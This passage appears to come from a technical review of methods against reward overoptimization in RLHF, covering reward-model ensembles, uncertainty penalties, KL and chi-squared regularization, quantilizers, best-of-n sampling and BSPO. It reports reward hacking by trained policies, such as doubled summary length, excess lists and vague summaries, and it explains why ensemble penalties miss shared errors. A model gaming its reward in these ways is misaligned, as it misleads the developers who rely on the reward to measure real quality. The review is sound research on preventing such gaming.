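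The result for adapters conflicts with Zhai and colleagues' findings. In dialogue, AdvPO beat the adapter ensemble by 46.5 points but beat PPO by only 11, so the adapters probably made the policy worse. Zhang and colleagues tried both ordinary adapters and Zhai and colleagues' more varied ones, and reported whichever did better. They may still have tuned a rival method less carefully than its inventors did. None of these penalised policies had more than seven billion parameters, so the experiments don't show how well the methods work on much larger models.

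*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) combines a reward model that predicts quantiles with a version of GRPO that takes account of the reward model's uncertainty. One of its tests ranks held-out responses by estimated uncertainty and measures how accurately the model predicts the scores of the less uncertain half. A good result means that low uncertainty indicates accuracy on ordinary responses, but an uncertainty penalty works only if the model also assigns high uncertainty to the responses it overrates.

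## Whether uncertainty estimates notice the errors that optimization exploits

When a reward model scores a bad response, y, above a better one, y′, an uncertainty penalty of k standard deviations corrects the ranking only if

k · [σ(y) − σ(y′)] > r̂(y) − r̂(y′).

If both responses have the same estimated uncertainty, no value of k is large enough. An uncertainty estimate that is accurate for most responses can still fail this test, because optimization selects the highest-scoring responses, which are not typical. Suppose the reward model overrates one response in 100 by enough to put it above all the others, and the estimated uncertainty of these overrated responses is no higher than that of the rest. Best-of-100 sampling will then return an overrated response 63% of the time.

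### Twenty-five reward models for each task

Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether separately trained reward models make different mistakes. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five models of each size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. For each task, they then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that are consistent with the source.

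The 25 largest models had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. Their scores diverged more on summaries that one of them had been used to select. When a model was used to select the best of 64 summaries, it scored the selected summary 2.21 points above an average one. Other models with the same pretraining seed scored it 1.96 points above average, and models with a different pretraining seed scored it 1.68 points above. Two models selected the same summary 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed, compared with 26% if they did not. The models' rankings of the policy's responses also increasingly diverged during reinforcement learning, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

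Pretraining is therefore an important source of differences between reward models, and an ensemble whose members share the same pretraining lacks that variety. Eisenstein and colleagues compared "pretrain ensembles", whose five members had different pretraining seeds, with "fine-tune ensembles", whose members shared a single pretraining seed. The table shows how often the best of 64 summaries beat one from the initial policy, according to a larger reward model.

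| Reward models | Mean | Mean − σ | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrain ensemble, 3 billion parameters | 90.0% | 89.5% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| Fine-tune ensemble, 3 billion | 87.3% | 87.2% | 86.7% | 86.8% |
| Pretrain ensemble, 220 million | 72.1% | 73.1% | 71.5% | 72.7% |

Single reward models had a win rate of 85.3% at the largest size and 68.5% at the smallest. When ensembles used the mean score, varying the pretraining seed raised the largest ensemble's lead over a single model from 2.0 points to 4.7. Penalising disagreement between ensemble members added one point at the smallest size and gave no gain at the largest. In the assistant task, the penalty lowered the win rate of the largest ensemble with varied pretraining seeds from 81.6% to 79.7%, removing about half of its lead over a single model.

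Reinforcement learning optimised more strongly against the ensembles. In the assistant task with the smallest reward models, halving the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.025 lowered the judge's score from 1.75 to 1.22 when the policy maximised the pretrain ensemble's mean. When the policy maximised the mean minus the standard deviation, the score fell further, from 1.70 to 0.64. Subtracting the standard deviation helped slightly with the fine-tune ensemble, where the score fell to 0.24 instead of 0.04.

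With larger reward models, pretrain ensembles showed no such fall, but the judge was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles. More reward hacking appeared under a second judge, a general language model not trained on those comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues are therefore less optimistic than Coste and colleagues, who used labels from a gold model instead of human choices.

### Reward hacks shared across the ensemble

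Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for ways in which the trained policies' responses differed sharply from the comparison data. They trained one policy on the mean of a pretrain ensemble and one on each of its five members, and found several reward hacks that the ensemble had not prevented:

- Reddit summaries became twice as long with the ensemble, and the longest passage copied from the post also doubled in length. In the comparison data, the preferred summaries were only slightly longer than the rejected ones and copied only slightly more.
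- About half of the assistant's answers contained lists, both with the ensemble and with three of its members. In the comparison data, lists appeared in about 8% of responses, whether raters had preferred or rejected them.
- News summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers with every member. A short, vague summary has fewer details that could contradict the source.

The evidence that all the members shared an error is stronger for length than for lists. Every member led to much longer summaries, but two led to far fewer lists than the others. These tests also used only the ensemble's mean, so a penalty for disagreement among members might have prevented some of the lists.

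*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found a similar failure in a language model trained on the judgements of several evaluator models. The model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths word problems, rose at first but fell with longer training, while the ensemble's reward continued to rise. The same collapse had occurred with a single evaluator. Errors in a gold model cannot explain this result, because the problems have known answers.

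### Why the members agree

Suppose raters make 90,000 comparisons between a 30-word summary and a 40-word one, and prefer the longer one 55% of the time. A reward model that scores summaries in proportion to their length will learn a bonus of log(0.55 / 0.45), or 0.20, for every ten words. Models trained on the same data will all learn this bonus, and resampling the data will change it by only about 0.007.

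Now suppose a policy writes a 230-word summary. The models score it 4.0 points above the 30-word one, which implies that raters would prefer it 98% of the time. The standard deviation of that difference across resampled datasets is only 0.13, so a penalty on ensemble disagreement would be very small even if every rater would find the summary far too long. Length was merely correlated with preference in the data, and every member of the ensemble extrapolated the correlation in the same way.

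Eisenstein and colleagues explain their results similarly. They cite earlier evidence that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where optimization can take a policy.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put this in general terms. They split the error of each of J reward models into a part c, which all of them share, and a part u of its own. If these parts are independent and the models' scores are on a common scale, then

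variance of the mean score's error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J,

expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1) / J,

where disagreement is the average squared distance of the members' scores from their mean. The shared part is missing from the second formula. The table compares two ensembles of five:

| | Var(c) | Var(u) | Error variance of the mean | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ensemble | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
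| Second ensemble | 0 | 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |

The second ensemble's mean is more accurate, but its members disagree four times as much, so a variance penalty would be four times as large even though there is less error to correct.

The formulas also suggest why a disagreement penalty often adds little to averaging. Disagreement measures the part of the error that averaging already reduces. In the first ensemble, the shared part makes up 1.0 of the 1.2 that remains after averaging, and using 100 members would lower the total only to 1.01. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging reward models from different training runs reduces reward hacking, but averaging can cancel only the errors that differ between runs.

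Afrin and Shihab also prove that no calculation on the members' scores can reveal a shared error. Let h be any function that assigns a number to each response and averages zero. Adding h to the true quality of every response and subtracting it from every member's error changes the shared error but leaves all the scores, and therefore the disagreement, the same. To tell the two cases apart, a developer needs outside evidence about quality or an assumption about what the errors can look like.

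### How well disagreement predicts error

Disagreement could still be useful if it predicted the errors that members do not share. Gleave and Irving (2022) ran an early test in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, with discouraging results. They trained ensembles on comparisons of summaries. All the members started from the same pretrained model, but each had a new random final layer and used a different random half of the data.

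They first used the ensemble's disagreement to choose which comparisons to label. If disagreement shows where a model has learned too little, labelling those comparisons should improve it more than labelling random ones. With 4,096 labels, none of the three selection methods they tried did significantly better than random choice.

That failure could have had other causes, so they also tested the uncertainty estimates directly. They trained an "oracle" model on all the human data and used it to generate the labels for a new ensemble, so they knew the true probability behind every label. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its actual error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. If disagreement and error are related in the way jointly normal variables are, a correlation of 0.36 means that the more uncertain of two predictions has the larger error about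 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The ensemble's average predictions were nonetheless well calibrated. When the ensemble gave a summary a 70% chance of being preferred, raters preferred it about 70% of the time. A reward model can therefore be well calibrated on average even if its uncertainty estimates don't identify which predictions are wrong. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they shared a pretrained model, and the later comparison of pretraining seeds supports this. But Gleave and Irving tested only summarization, and they measured errors on existing summaries, not on the output of a policy trained to exploit the ensemble.

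Small ensembles add sampling error. For normally distributed scores, Hahami and colleagues give the relative error of a variance estimated from K members as √(2 / (K − 1)), which is 71% for five members. Reducing it to 10% would take 201 members. These errors also help a policy avoid the penalty. If 100 responses all have the same true variance, a five-member ensemble will estimate the variance of about nine of them at less than a quarter of its true value. A search for high penalised scores will favour those nine because their penalties are too small. Adding members would reduce this sampling error, but not the errors that the members share.

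### Accurate bounds on ordinary responses

*RewardUQ* compares four methods of estimating a reward and its uncertainty:

- an ensemble of small networks that all take their input from one frozen language model;
- an ensemble of low-rank adapters;
- a policy trained by direct preference optimization, run several times with random parts of its final layer's input switched off (dropout);
- a Bayesian linear head, which places a normal posterior on the weights of the final layer.

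The researchers trained each method on three preference datasets and tested it on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with known preferences. Each method gives every response an interval, its estimated reward plus or minus a multiple of its uncertainty. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses do not overlap. A good method makes many confident predictions that are right and few that are wrong, so the researchers rank methods by

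(confident and right) / (right + 0.2 · wrong) − (confident and wrong) / (wrong + 0.2 · right).

A method that gets 80 out of 100 pairs right, 60 of them confidently, scores 0.58 if it makes 5 of its 20 mistakes confidently and 0.16 if it makes all 20 confidently.

They also measured the calibration error of the bounds, which is how far the true frequency of a preference fell outside the predicted range. This error was below 0.01 for all four methods on the two models they examined most closely. Very wide intervals would also produce a low error, so the measure means little without the ranking score.

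The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings but scored lower than the ensemble of small networks on one dataset. The size of the language model and its initialization mattered more than the method. The two methods that use a frozen language model did much better when it had already been fine-tuned as a reward model. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

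The finding about initialization may conflict with the need for diversity. Starting every member from one well-trained reward model makes the bounds more accurate on benchmark pairs, but the members may then all inherit that model's errors. *RewardUQ* cannot settle this, because it leaves out policy optimization to study the estimates in isolation.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* calibrates its estimates with conformal prediction, which adjusts the width of its intervals until they contain a chosen share of held-out scores. The standard guarantee no longer holds when the policy's responses begin to differ from the held-out ones.

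### Distance from the comparison data

Eisenstein and colleagues recommend estimates that explicitly represent how far a response is from the comparison data, which a Gaussian process can do. In the length example, suppose the process treats two summaries as related only if their lengths are within a few dozen words of each other. The 230-word summary is then so far from the data that its mean and standard deviation return to their values before training, so the bonus of 4.0 disappears and the uncertainty is high.

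This protection depends on the designer's choice of kernel, the function that measures how closely related two responses are. If the kernel treats summaries whose lengths differ by hundreds of words as closely related, the Gaussian process will extrapolate the trend with little uncertainty. The Bayesian linear head in *RewardUQ* is equivalent to a Gaussian process with a linear kernel. Its uncertainty grows with distance, but so does the predicted reward. In the length example, the predicted reward is always about 30 times its standard deviation, so a penalty of k standard deviations would need k above 30 to stop the policy from writing ever longer summaries.

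Distance is also measured in some set of features, usually those of the pretrained network. If a thorough answer and a padded one have almost the same features, a head that uses those features cannot separate them. Eisenstein and colleagues similarly criticize methods that compute a set of plausible rewards analytically, such as those of Zhu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, because these methods account for the limited number of comparisons but not for flaws in the representation.

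Some reward hacks may not be far from the data. In the assistant data, 8% of responses contained lists, so a single answer with a list is not unusual. The policy's output was strange only because half of its answers contained one. A distance estimate would be more likely to detect the overlong summaries than the excess lists.

Zhang and colleagues' penalty, which is based on the reward model's last layer and is distance-aware in this sense, beat ordinary reinforcement learning in summarization. This shows that such estimates can help, but not that they detect errors an ensemble would share. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies the idea to best-of-n sampling, with a penalty intended to be high for responses unlike the policy's typical ones. A direct test would check whether the distance estimate is high for reward hacks that the members of an ensemble agree on, such as the doubled summaries.

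### When every function in the posterior is wrong

A reward posterior describes uncertainty about which function in a chosen class is right, but not the chance that the whole class is wrong. In the length example, the class contained only linear functions of length. The posterior was correct within that class, but the class didn't include the true reward, which falls when summaries get too long. More comparisons of 30-word and 40-word summaries would narrow the posterior but wouldn't add the missing function to the class.

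A designer can widen the class. Let d be the number of extra words, in tens, and let the reward be a · d + b · d². The comparisons all have d = 1, so they determine a + b, which is 0.20, but say nothing about b alone. At d = 20 the predicted reward is

20 · (a + b) + 380 · b.

If b has a prior mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01, the prediction is still 4.0, but its standard deviation rises from 0.13 to 3.8. A penalty with k = 1.64 now lowers the score to −2.2, so the score no longer favors the long summary.

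With the wider class, the uncertainty estimate reflects an error it previously missed, but the size of that uncertainty comes entirely from the prior. If the standard deviation for b were 0.001, the penalised score would be 3.3 and the policy would still write the long summary. No number of comparisons between 30-word and 40-word summaries can show which prior is better. Showing raters a few very long summaries would quickly settle this, but the designer first has to think of length as a possible problem, and a language model's responses vary in far more ways than anyone can list.

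Outside evidence about the policy's own responses doesn't require this foresight, but it has to be independent of the reward models. A judge cannot reveal mistakes that it shares with them, which may be why the judge trained on the same comparisons detected less reward hacking than the general language model did. A judge with independent errors makes the reward models' shared error look larger than it is. Afrin and Shihab show that noise in the judge's ratings looks exactly like an error shared by every reward model. If the true shared error has a variance of 1 and the judge's noise has a variance of 0.5, the shared error will appear to have a variance of 1.5.

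One proposal is to use two judges whose errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's. The developer calculates the ensemble members' errors against each judge and takes the covariance between the two sets of results, which removes both judges' noise. The method works best when the judges are of different kinds, such as a program that verifies answers exactly and a separate language model, since two similar language models could easily share the error the developer is trying to find.

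## Whether staying close to a reference policy is enough

Uncertainty estimates can miss errors that every plausible reward function shares, so some researchers instead limit how far the agent may move from a reference policy. Reward models learn from comparisons between ordinary responses, often generated by the reference policy, and should be most reliable on similar responses. If so, an agent needs only this limit and one learned reward, rather than a posterior over reward functions.

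In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, an early version of this idea. It ranks the reference policy's possible responses by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their reference probabilities. No response becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the reference policy, so the average harm is at most 1/q times as large, even if the utility function doesn't account for that harm. If the reference policy does an average of 0.001 units of harm per response, a quantilizer with q = 1% does an average of at most 0.1.

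### What a KL penalty limits

A KL penalty protects less. The divergence averages the logarithm of the factor by which each response's probability has changed, and logarithms grow slowly. Suppose the reference policy gives a certain response one time in a million. A policy that gives it 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, has a KL divergence from the reference of only 0.08. If the reward model overrates that response by 1,000 points, the policy's learned reward rises by 10 while its true quality stays the same.

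Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that the danger depends on how quickly very high scores become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. They prove that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy reaches any average learned reward, however high, with a KL divergence as close to zero as anyone likes. To construct it, they pick a threshold t and raise the total probability of scores above t to c/t. This adds about c or more to the average, while the KL divergence is roughly

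(c/t) · log( (c/t) / P(score > t) ),

which shrinks to zero as t grows. The table takes c = 10 and a reward that exceeds t with probability 1/t³.

| Threshold t | Reference probability of a higher score | New probability | KL divergence | Gain in learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10⁶ | 10% | 1.06 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1% | 0.15 | 15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 15 |

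If the probability of exceeding t were e^(−t) instead, no policy could raise the average by even 10 with a KL divergence below 7.6.

When the errors are heavy-tailed but true quality is not, the true return of these policies approaches a value no higher than the reference policy's as their KL divergence approaches zero. "Catastrophic" here means losing all the benefit of optimization, not doing great harm. But by the same theorem, a small KL divergence does not limit the average harm if the harm in the reference policy's rare responses is heavy-tailed.

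The theorem proves that such policies exist but leaves open whether training will find them. Kwa and colleagues expect that under a fixed KL coefficient the learned reward and the divergence will more often grow together, which leaves room for real improvement. They worry more about holding the divergence at a target value, because a policy can then raise its learned reward by making a few exploits more extreme while its other responses get worse.

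If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true return without limit. This can fail when light-tailed errors depend on quality, even if they average zero at every level of quality. Suppose quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when quality is between −1 and 1 but is zero otherwise. Almost every very high score then comes from a mediocre response with a large error, so selecting ever higher scores brings average quality back to zero.

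Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and seven billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a chat model were roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, and the best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. But it was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the reference policy, while raising the average reward by only about 0.02. This is some evidence of light tails, though the search covered a tiny share of possible sequences and measured rewards rather than errors. Since overoptimization has occurred in other experiments, Kwa and colleagues suspect that real errors depend on quality. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

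### A penalty that grows faster

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose a stricter measure of distance, the chi-squared divergence. It depends on a policy's coverage coefficient,

C(π) = E_π[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ],

the average factor by which the policy has raised the probability of its own responses. The reference policy has a coefficient of 1, and a high value means that the policy relies on responses the reference policy seldom gives. The penalty is β · (C(π) − 1) / 2.

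Coverage matters because it limits how much the reward model's errors can grow. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

E_π[ |error| ] ≤ √( C(π) · E_ref[ error² ] ).

The last factor is the mean squared error on the reference policy's own responses. In the example of the one-in-a-million response, it is 1, because the error of 1,000 on that response squares to a million and is multiplied by a probability of one in a million. The policy that gives this response 1% of the time has a coverage coefficient of 101, so its average error is at most 10.05. Its actual average error is 10, which its KL divergence of 0.08 did not indicate.

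Under the chi-squared penalty, the best policy for a learned reward r̂ is

π(y) = π_ref(y) · max( 0, (r̂(y) − λ) / β ),

where λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. A response's probability grows in a straight line with its reward, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. The two penalties treat common responses almost identically but differ enormously on rare ones, as these two cases with β = 1 show:

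| Responses that score higher than all the others | Share under KL penalty | Share under chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the reference policy's responses, by 1 point | 73% | 75% |
| One response in a million, by 20 points | 99.8% | 0.002% |

Huang, Zhan and colleagues build this penalty into direct preference optimization. They combine the two penalties by replacing log z in the usual loss with z + log z, where z is the ratio of a response's new probability to its reference probability. They prove that the number of comparisons needed to match any given policy depends on how well the data cover that policy, whereas without pessimism it typically depends on the worst-covered policy the model could learn. Their method therefore competes with the best policy that the data cover well, and is never much worse than the reference policy. Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic agent had a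 similar guarantee, but only for rewards linear in known features.

The result assumes that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model. For more general preferences, Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve this guarantee.

### Imitation as a worst case

Distance penalties and worst-case objectives can also turn out to be the same thing. In Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, the agent chooses a policy and an imaginary opponent chooses a reward function, which must still fit the comparisons reasonably well. The objective is

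max over π of min over r of { L(r) + η · ( E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ) }.

L(r) is the usual loss on the comparisons, η sets the strength of the opponent, and "base" is a distribution of acceptable responses, such as the ones raters preferred. The problem simplifies in three steps:

1. Under mild conditions, the order of the maximum and minimum does not matter. For a fixed r, the best policy π_r is the standard solution under a KL penalty, with normalising constant Z, so E_π[r] − β · KL equals β · log Z.
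2. Since r = β · log(π_r / π_ref) + β · log Z, subtracting E_base[r] cancels β · log Z and leaves −β · E_base[log(π_r / π_ref)].
3. Writing L(r) in terms of π_r gives the DPO loss.

The developer therefore minimises

DPO loss − η · β · E_base[ log π(y) ].

The second term is an ordinary imitation loss, which trains the model to give the base responses a high probability. Many developers already add one for practical reasons. On this analysis, adding it also guards against the worst plausible reward function, without computing a set of plausible functions.

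Liu and colleagues illustrate the benefit of an imitation loss with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The only comparison in the data favours the best response over the middle one. The DPO loss is lowest when the middle response has a probability of zero, however the policy divides the rest between the best response and the worst. A policy that gives each of them half the time therefore minimises the loss. Adding an imitation loss on the preferred response makes the policy always give the best one. A larger KL coefficient would not do the same, because in DPO it changes the size of each example's effect on the model but not the direction.

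Liu and colleagues report that adding the imitation loss improved on DPO for two series of seven-billion-parameter chat models. But Huang, Zhan and colleagues object that the guarantees for this approach require the set of possible policies to be convex, meaning that any mixture of two policies in the set is also in the set. They prove that without this condition the method can lose the coverage guarantee. Language models do not satisfy the condition, so the guarantees do not carry over to them, though the imitation loss may still help in practice.

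### Why best-of-n gets worse

Best-of-n sampling limits distance through the number of responses, since it can make no response more than n times as likely as before. Its coverage coefficient is therefore at most n. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use this fact to explain why performance eventually falls. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's responses, R the range of the rewards, and C the coverage coefficient of some good policy. Apart from constants and logarithms, best-of-n falls short of that policy by at most

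R · C / n + ε · √n.

The first term falls with n because more draws are more likely to include a good response. The second rises because they are also more likely to include a badly overrated one. With R = 1, C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the sum is about 1.0 at n = 10, 0.19 at n = 160 and 1.0 again at n = 10,000.

Huang, Block and colleagues prove that in the worst cases, even with the ideal n, best-of-n has a shortfall proportional to ε^(2/3), while the best possible method has one proportional to ε. Reducing the reward model's error tenfold would then shrink best-of-n's shortfall by a factor of 4.6 instead of 10. Best-of-n reaches the better rate if the good policy never makes any response many times more likely than the reference policy does.

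Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, samples from the best policy under the chi-squared penalty without training a new model:

1. It draws N responses from the reference policy and scores them.
2. It finds the λ for which the average of max(0, (r̂ − λ) / β) over these responses is 1.
3. It draws new responses one at a time and accepts each with probability max(0, (r̂ − λ) / β) / M, where M = (R − λ) / β.
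4. It returns the first response it accepts. If it accepts none of the N, it returns one more draw from the reference policy.

Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C equally often, their learned rewards are 5, 3 and 3, and R = 5. With β = 2, λ is 5/3. The method always accepts A and accepts B and C 40% of the time each, so it returns A in 56% of cases. With a KL penalty and the same β, the figure was 58%.

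In best-of-n, n sets both the amount of computation and the degree of caution, while InferenceTimePessimism sets them separately. With a suitable β, its shortfall is at most proportional to √C · ε, which matches the theoretical limit. Drawing more responses does not weaken this guarantee. The number of draws it needs is roughly proportional to R / β, whereas sampling from the KL-penalised policy in the same way can require exp(R / β) draws, or about 500 million when R / β is 20.

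Huang, Block and colleagues tested the method on school mathematics (GSM8K), mathematics and chemistry questions from the MMLU benchmark, and harder mathematics problems (MATH). The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. Each cell gives the result for InferenceTimePessimism first and best-of-8,192 second.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
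|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | 0.9, −5.6 | −0.7, −5.6 | 3.4, 3.3 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 5.6, 4.1 | 14.3, 7.6 | 18.4, 15.4 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 12.0, 12.1 | 24.5, 25.4 | 41.5, 41.7 |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | 12.4, 13.1 | 21.1, 16.2 | 26.7, 21.7 |

The pessimistic method did better in eight of the 12 cases, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The clearest difference was on GSM8K with the weakest reward model, where the method prevented a loss of accuracy but brought almost no gain. The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because the researchers reported the best β they tried but did not choose the best n. Their theory predicts that a well-chosen n is close to optimal when answers are either right or wrong, as they are for these questions.

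### The case for well-tuned best-of-n

Adam Block, a co-author of that paper, later defended best-of-n under a different measure of success in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026). Sriraman and Block argue that developers who learn from comparisons have no numerical true reward to average, so they should instead measure the win rate, the probability that a policy's response is better than one from the reference policy. They measure a reward model's error by ε_pw, the share of pairs of reference responses that the model puts in the wrong order, with ties counted as half an error.

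Under the win-rate measure, they prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The examples in which best-of-n failed in the earlier paper involve rare responses with very large true rewards, which barely affect the win rate. They also construct problems in which the chi-squared method is worse than their own alternative by an arbitrarily large factor.

Performance can still fall if n is too large. To prevent this, Sriraman and Block draw N responses and return one at random from the top 1/M of them. This is a quantilizer with q = 1/M. Extra draws only make the cut-off more accurate, and no response becomes much more than M times as likely as it was under the reference policy. The method needs no estimate of λ and no second round of sampling, but a developer still has to choose M.

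Their proof implies that, with many draws, the true win rate is at least

1 − 1/(2M) − M · ε_pw.

If the reward model misorders 5% of pairs, the best choice is M ≈ 3, which guarantees a win rate of 68%. If it misorders more than 12.5%, the guarantee drops below the 50% that the reference policy achieves against itself. The method may do much better in practice, but Sriraman and Block ran no experiments.

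The choice of measure also matters for safety, because a policy that improves 99 responses in 100 and does terrible harm in the other has a 99% win rate. Developers who care how bad the worst responses are need to measure average reward or harm, so the earlier paper's criticism of best-of-n still applies to them.

### Distance from the reward model's data

Staying close to the initial policy is only a proxy for staying in the region where a reward model is reliable. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, try to measure that region directly. They train the reward model both to score responses and to predict the next token of the responses in its comparison data. Their method, BSPO, assigns the lowest possible value to any token that this predictor gives zero probability. Any implementation needs a cut-off, because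 a neural network never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. Other tokens keep their ordinary values, so the policy may move far from its starting point as long as it produces only tokens that the comparison data supports.

The predictor identified less reliable scores. The reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs of supported responses, compared with 58.1% of pairs of unsupported ones. Unsupported responses became more common as ordinary training went on.

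Dai and colleagues then trained a seven-billion-parameter policy against proxies of three sizes, from 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters. BSPO reached the highest gold score with all three. Most other methods overoptimized, including a KL penalty and two cautious ensembles of four reward models. BSPO also avoided overoptimization at KL divergences where policies trained with a KL penalty were already getting worse.

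These results support measuring distance from the reward model's data instead of from the initial policy. However, the proof guarantees only that BSPO finds the supported policy with the highest learned reward. The reward model was still wrong on about a quarter of supported pairs, and BSPO does not correct those errors.

### Unusual responses and misjudged ones

A distance penalty and an uncertainty penalty fail on different responses. If a policy always gives a response with reference probability p, its KL penalty is β · log(1/p). The table compares this KL penalty with an uncertainty penalty of k standard deviations of the reward posterior in four hypothetical cases, with β = k = 1.

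| Response | Reference probability | KL charge | Uncertainty charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual but certainly good | 0.01% | 9.2 | 0 |
| Ordinary but overrated, with reward models that disagree | 40% | 0.9 | 5 |
| Ordinary but overrated, with reward models that agree | 40% | 0.9 | 0 |
| Unusual and overrated, with reward models that agree | 0.01% | 9.2 | 0 |

If the unusual good response is worth 6 and the alternatives are worth 2, the KL penalty will keep the policy from using it much, even though it is clearly better. BSPO would allow it if similar responses appear in the comparison data. An uncertainty penalty won't lower its score, but only if the posterior correctly shows that it is good.

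Neither kind of penalty stops a policy from favoring an ordinary response that every reward model overrates. The excess lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments are an example. If the reference policy used lists 8% of the time, as in the comparison data, raising that share to half would add only about 0.6 to the KL divergence. Penalizing distance from the reference policy is more useful against the overlong summaries, which were far from typical.

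The inequality behind the chi-squared penalty suggests why the two approaches might work well together. It bounds a policy's average error by the square root of the product of its coverage coefficient and the reward model's mean squared error. A distance penalty lowers the coverage coefficient, and averaging several reward models lowers the mean squared error. Cutting the coverage coefficient from 100 to 25 halves the bound. Averaging five models lowers it by a further 23% if their individual and shared errors are equally large.

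Experiments that combine ensembles with a KL penalty support the same conclusion. Coste and colleagues' cautious ensembles needed a much weaker KL penalty than a single reward model did, but Eisenstein and colleagues' penalised ensemble could not replace the KL penalty. Both results come from small reward models. There is even less evidence for combining uncertainty with the stricter measures of distance. Huang, Block and colleagues used one reward model at a time, and Dai and colleagues' main experiments compared BSPO with ensembles instead of adding it to them.
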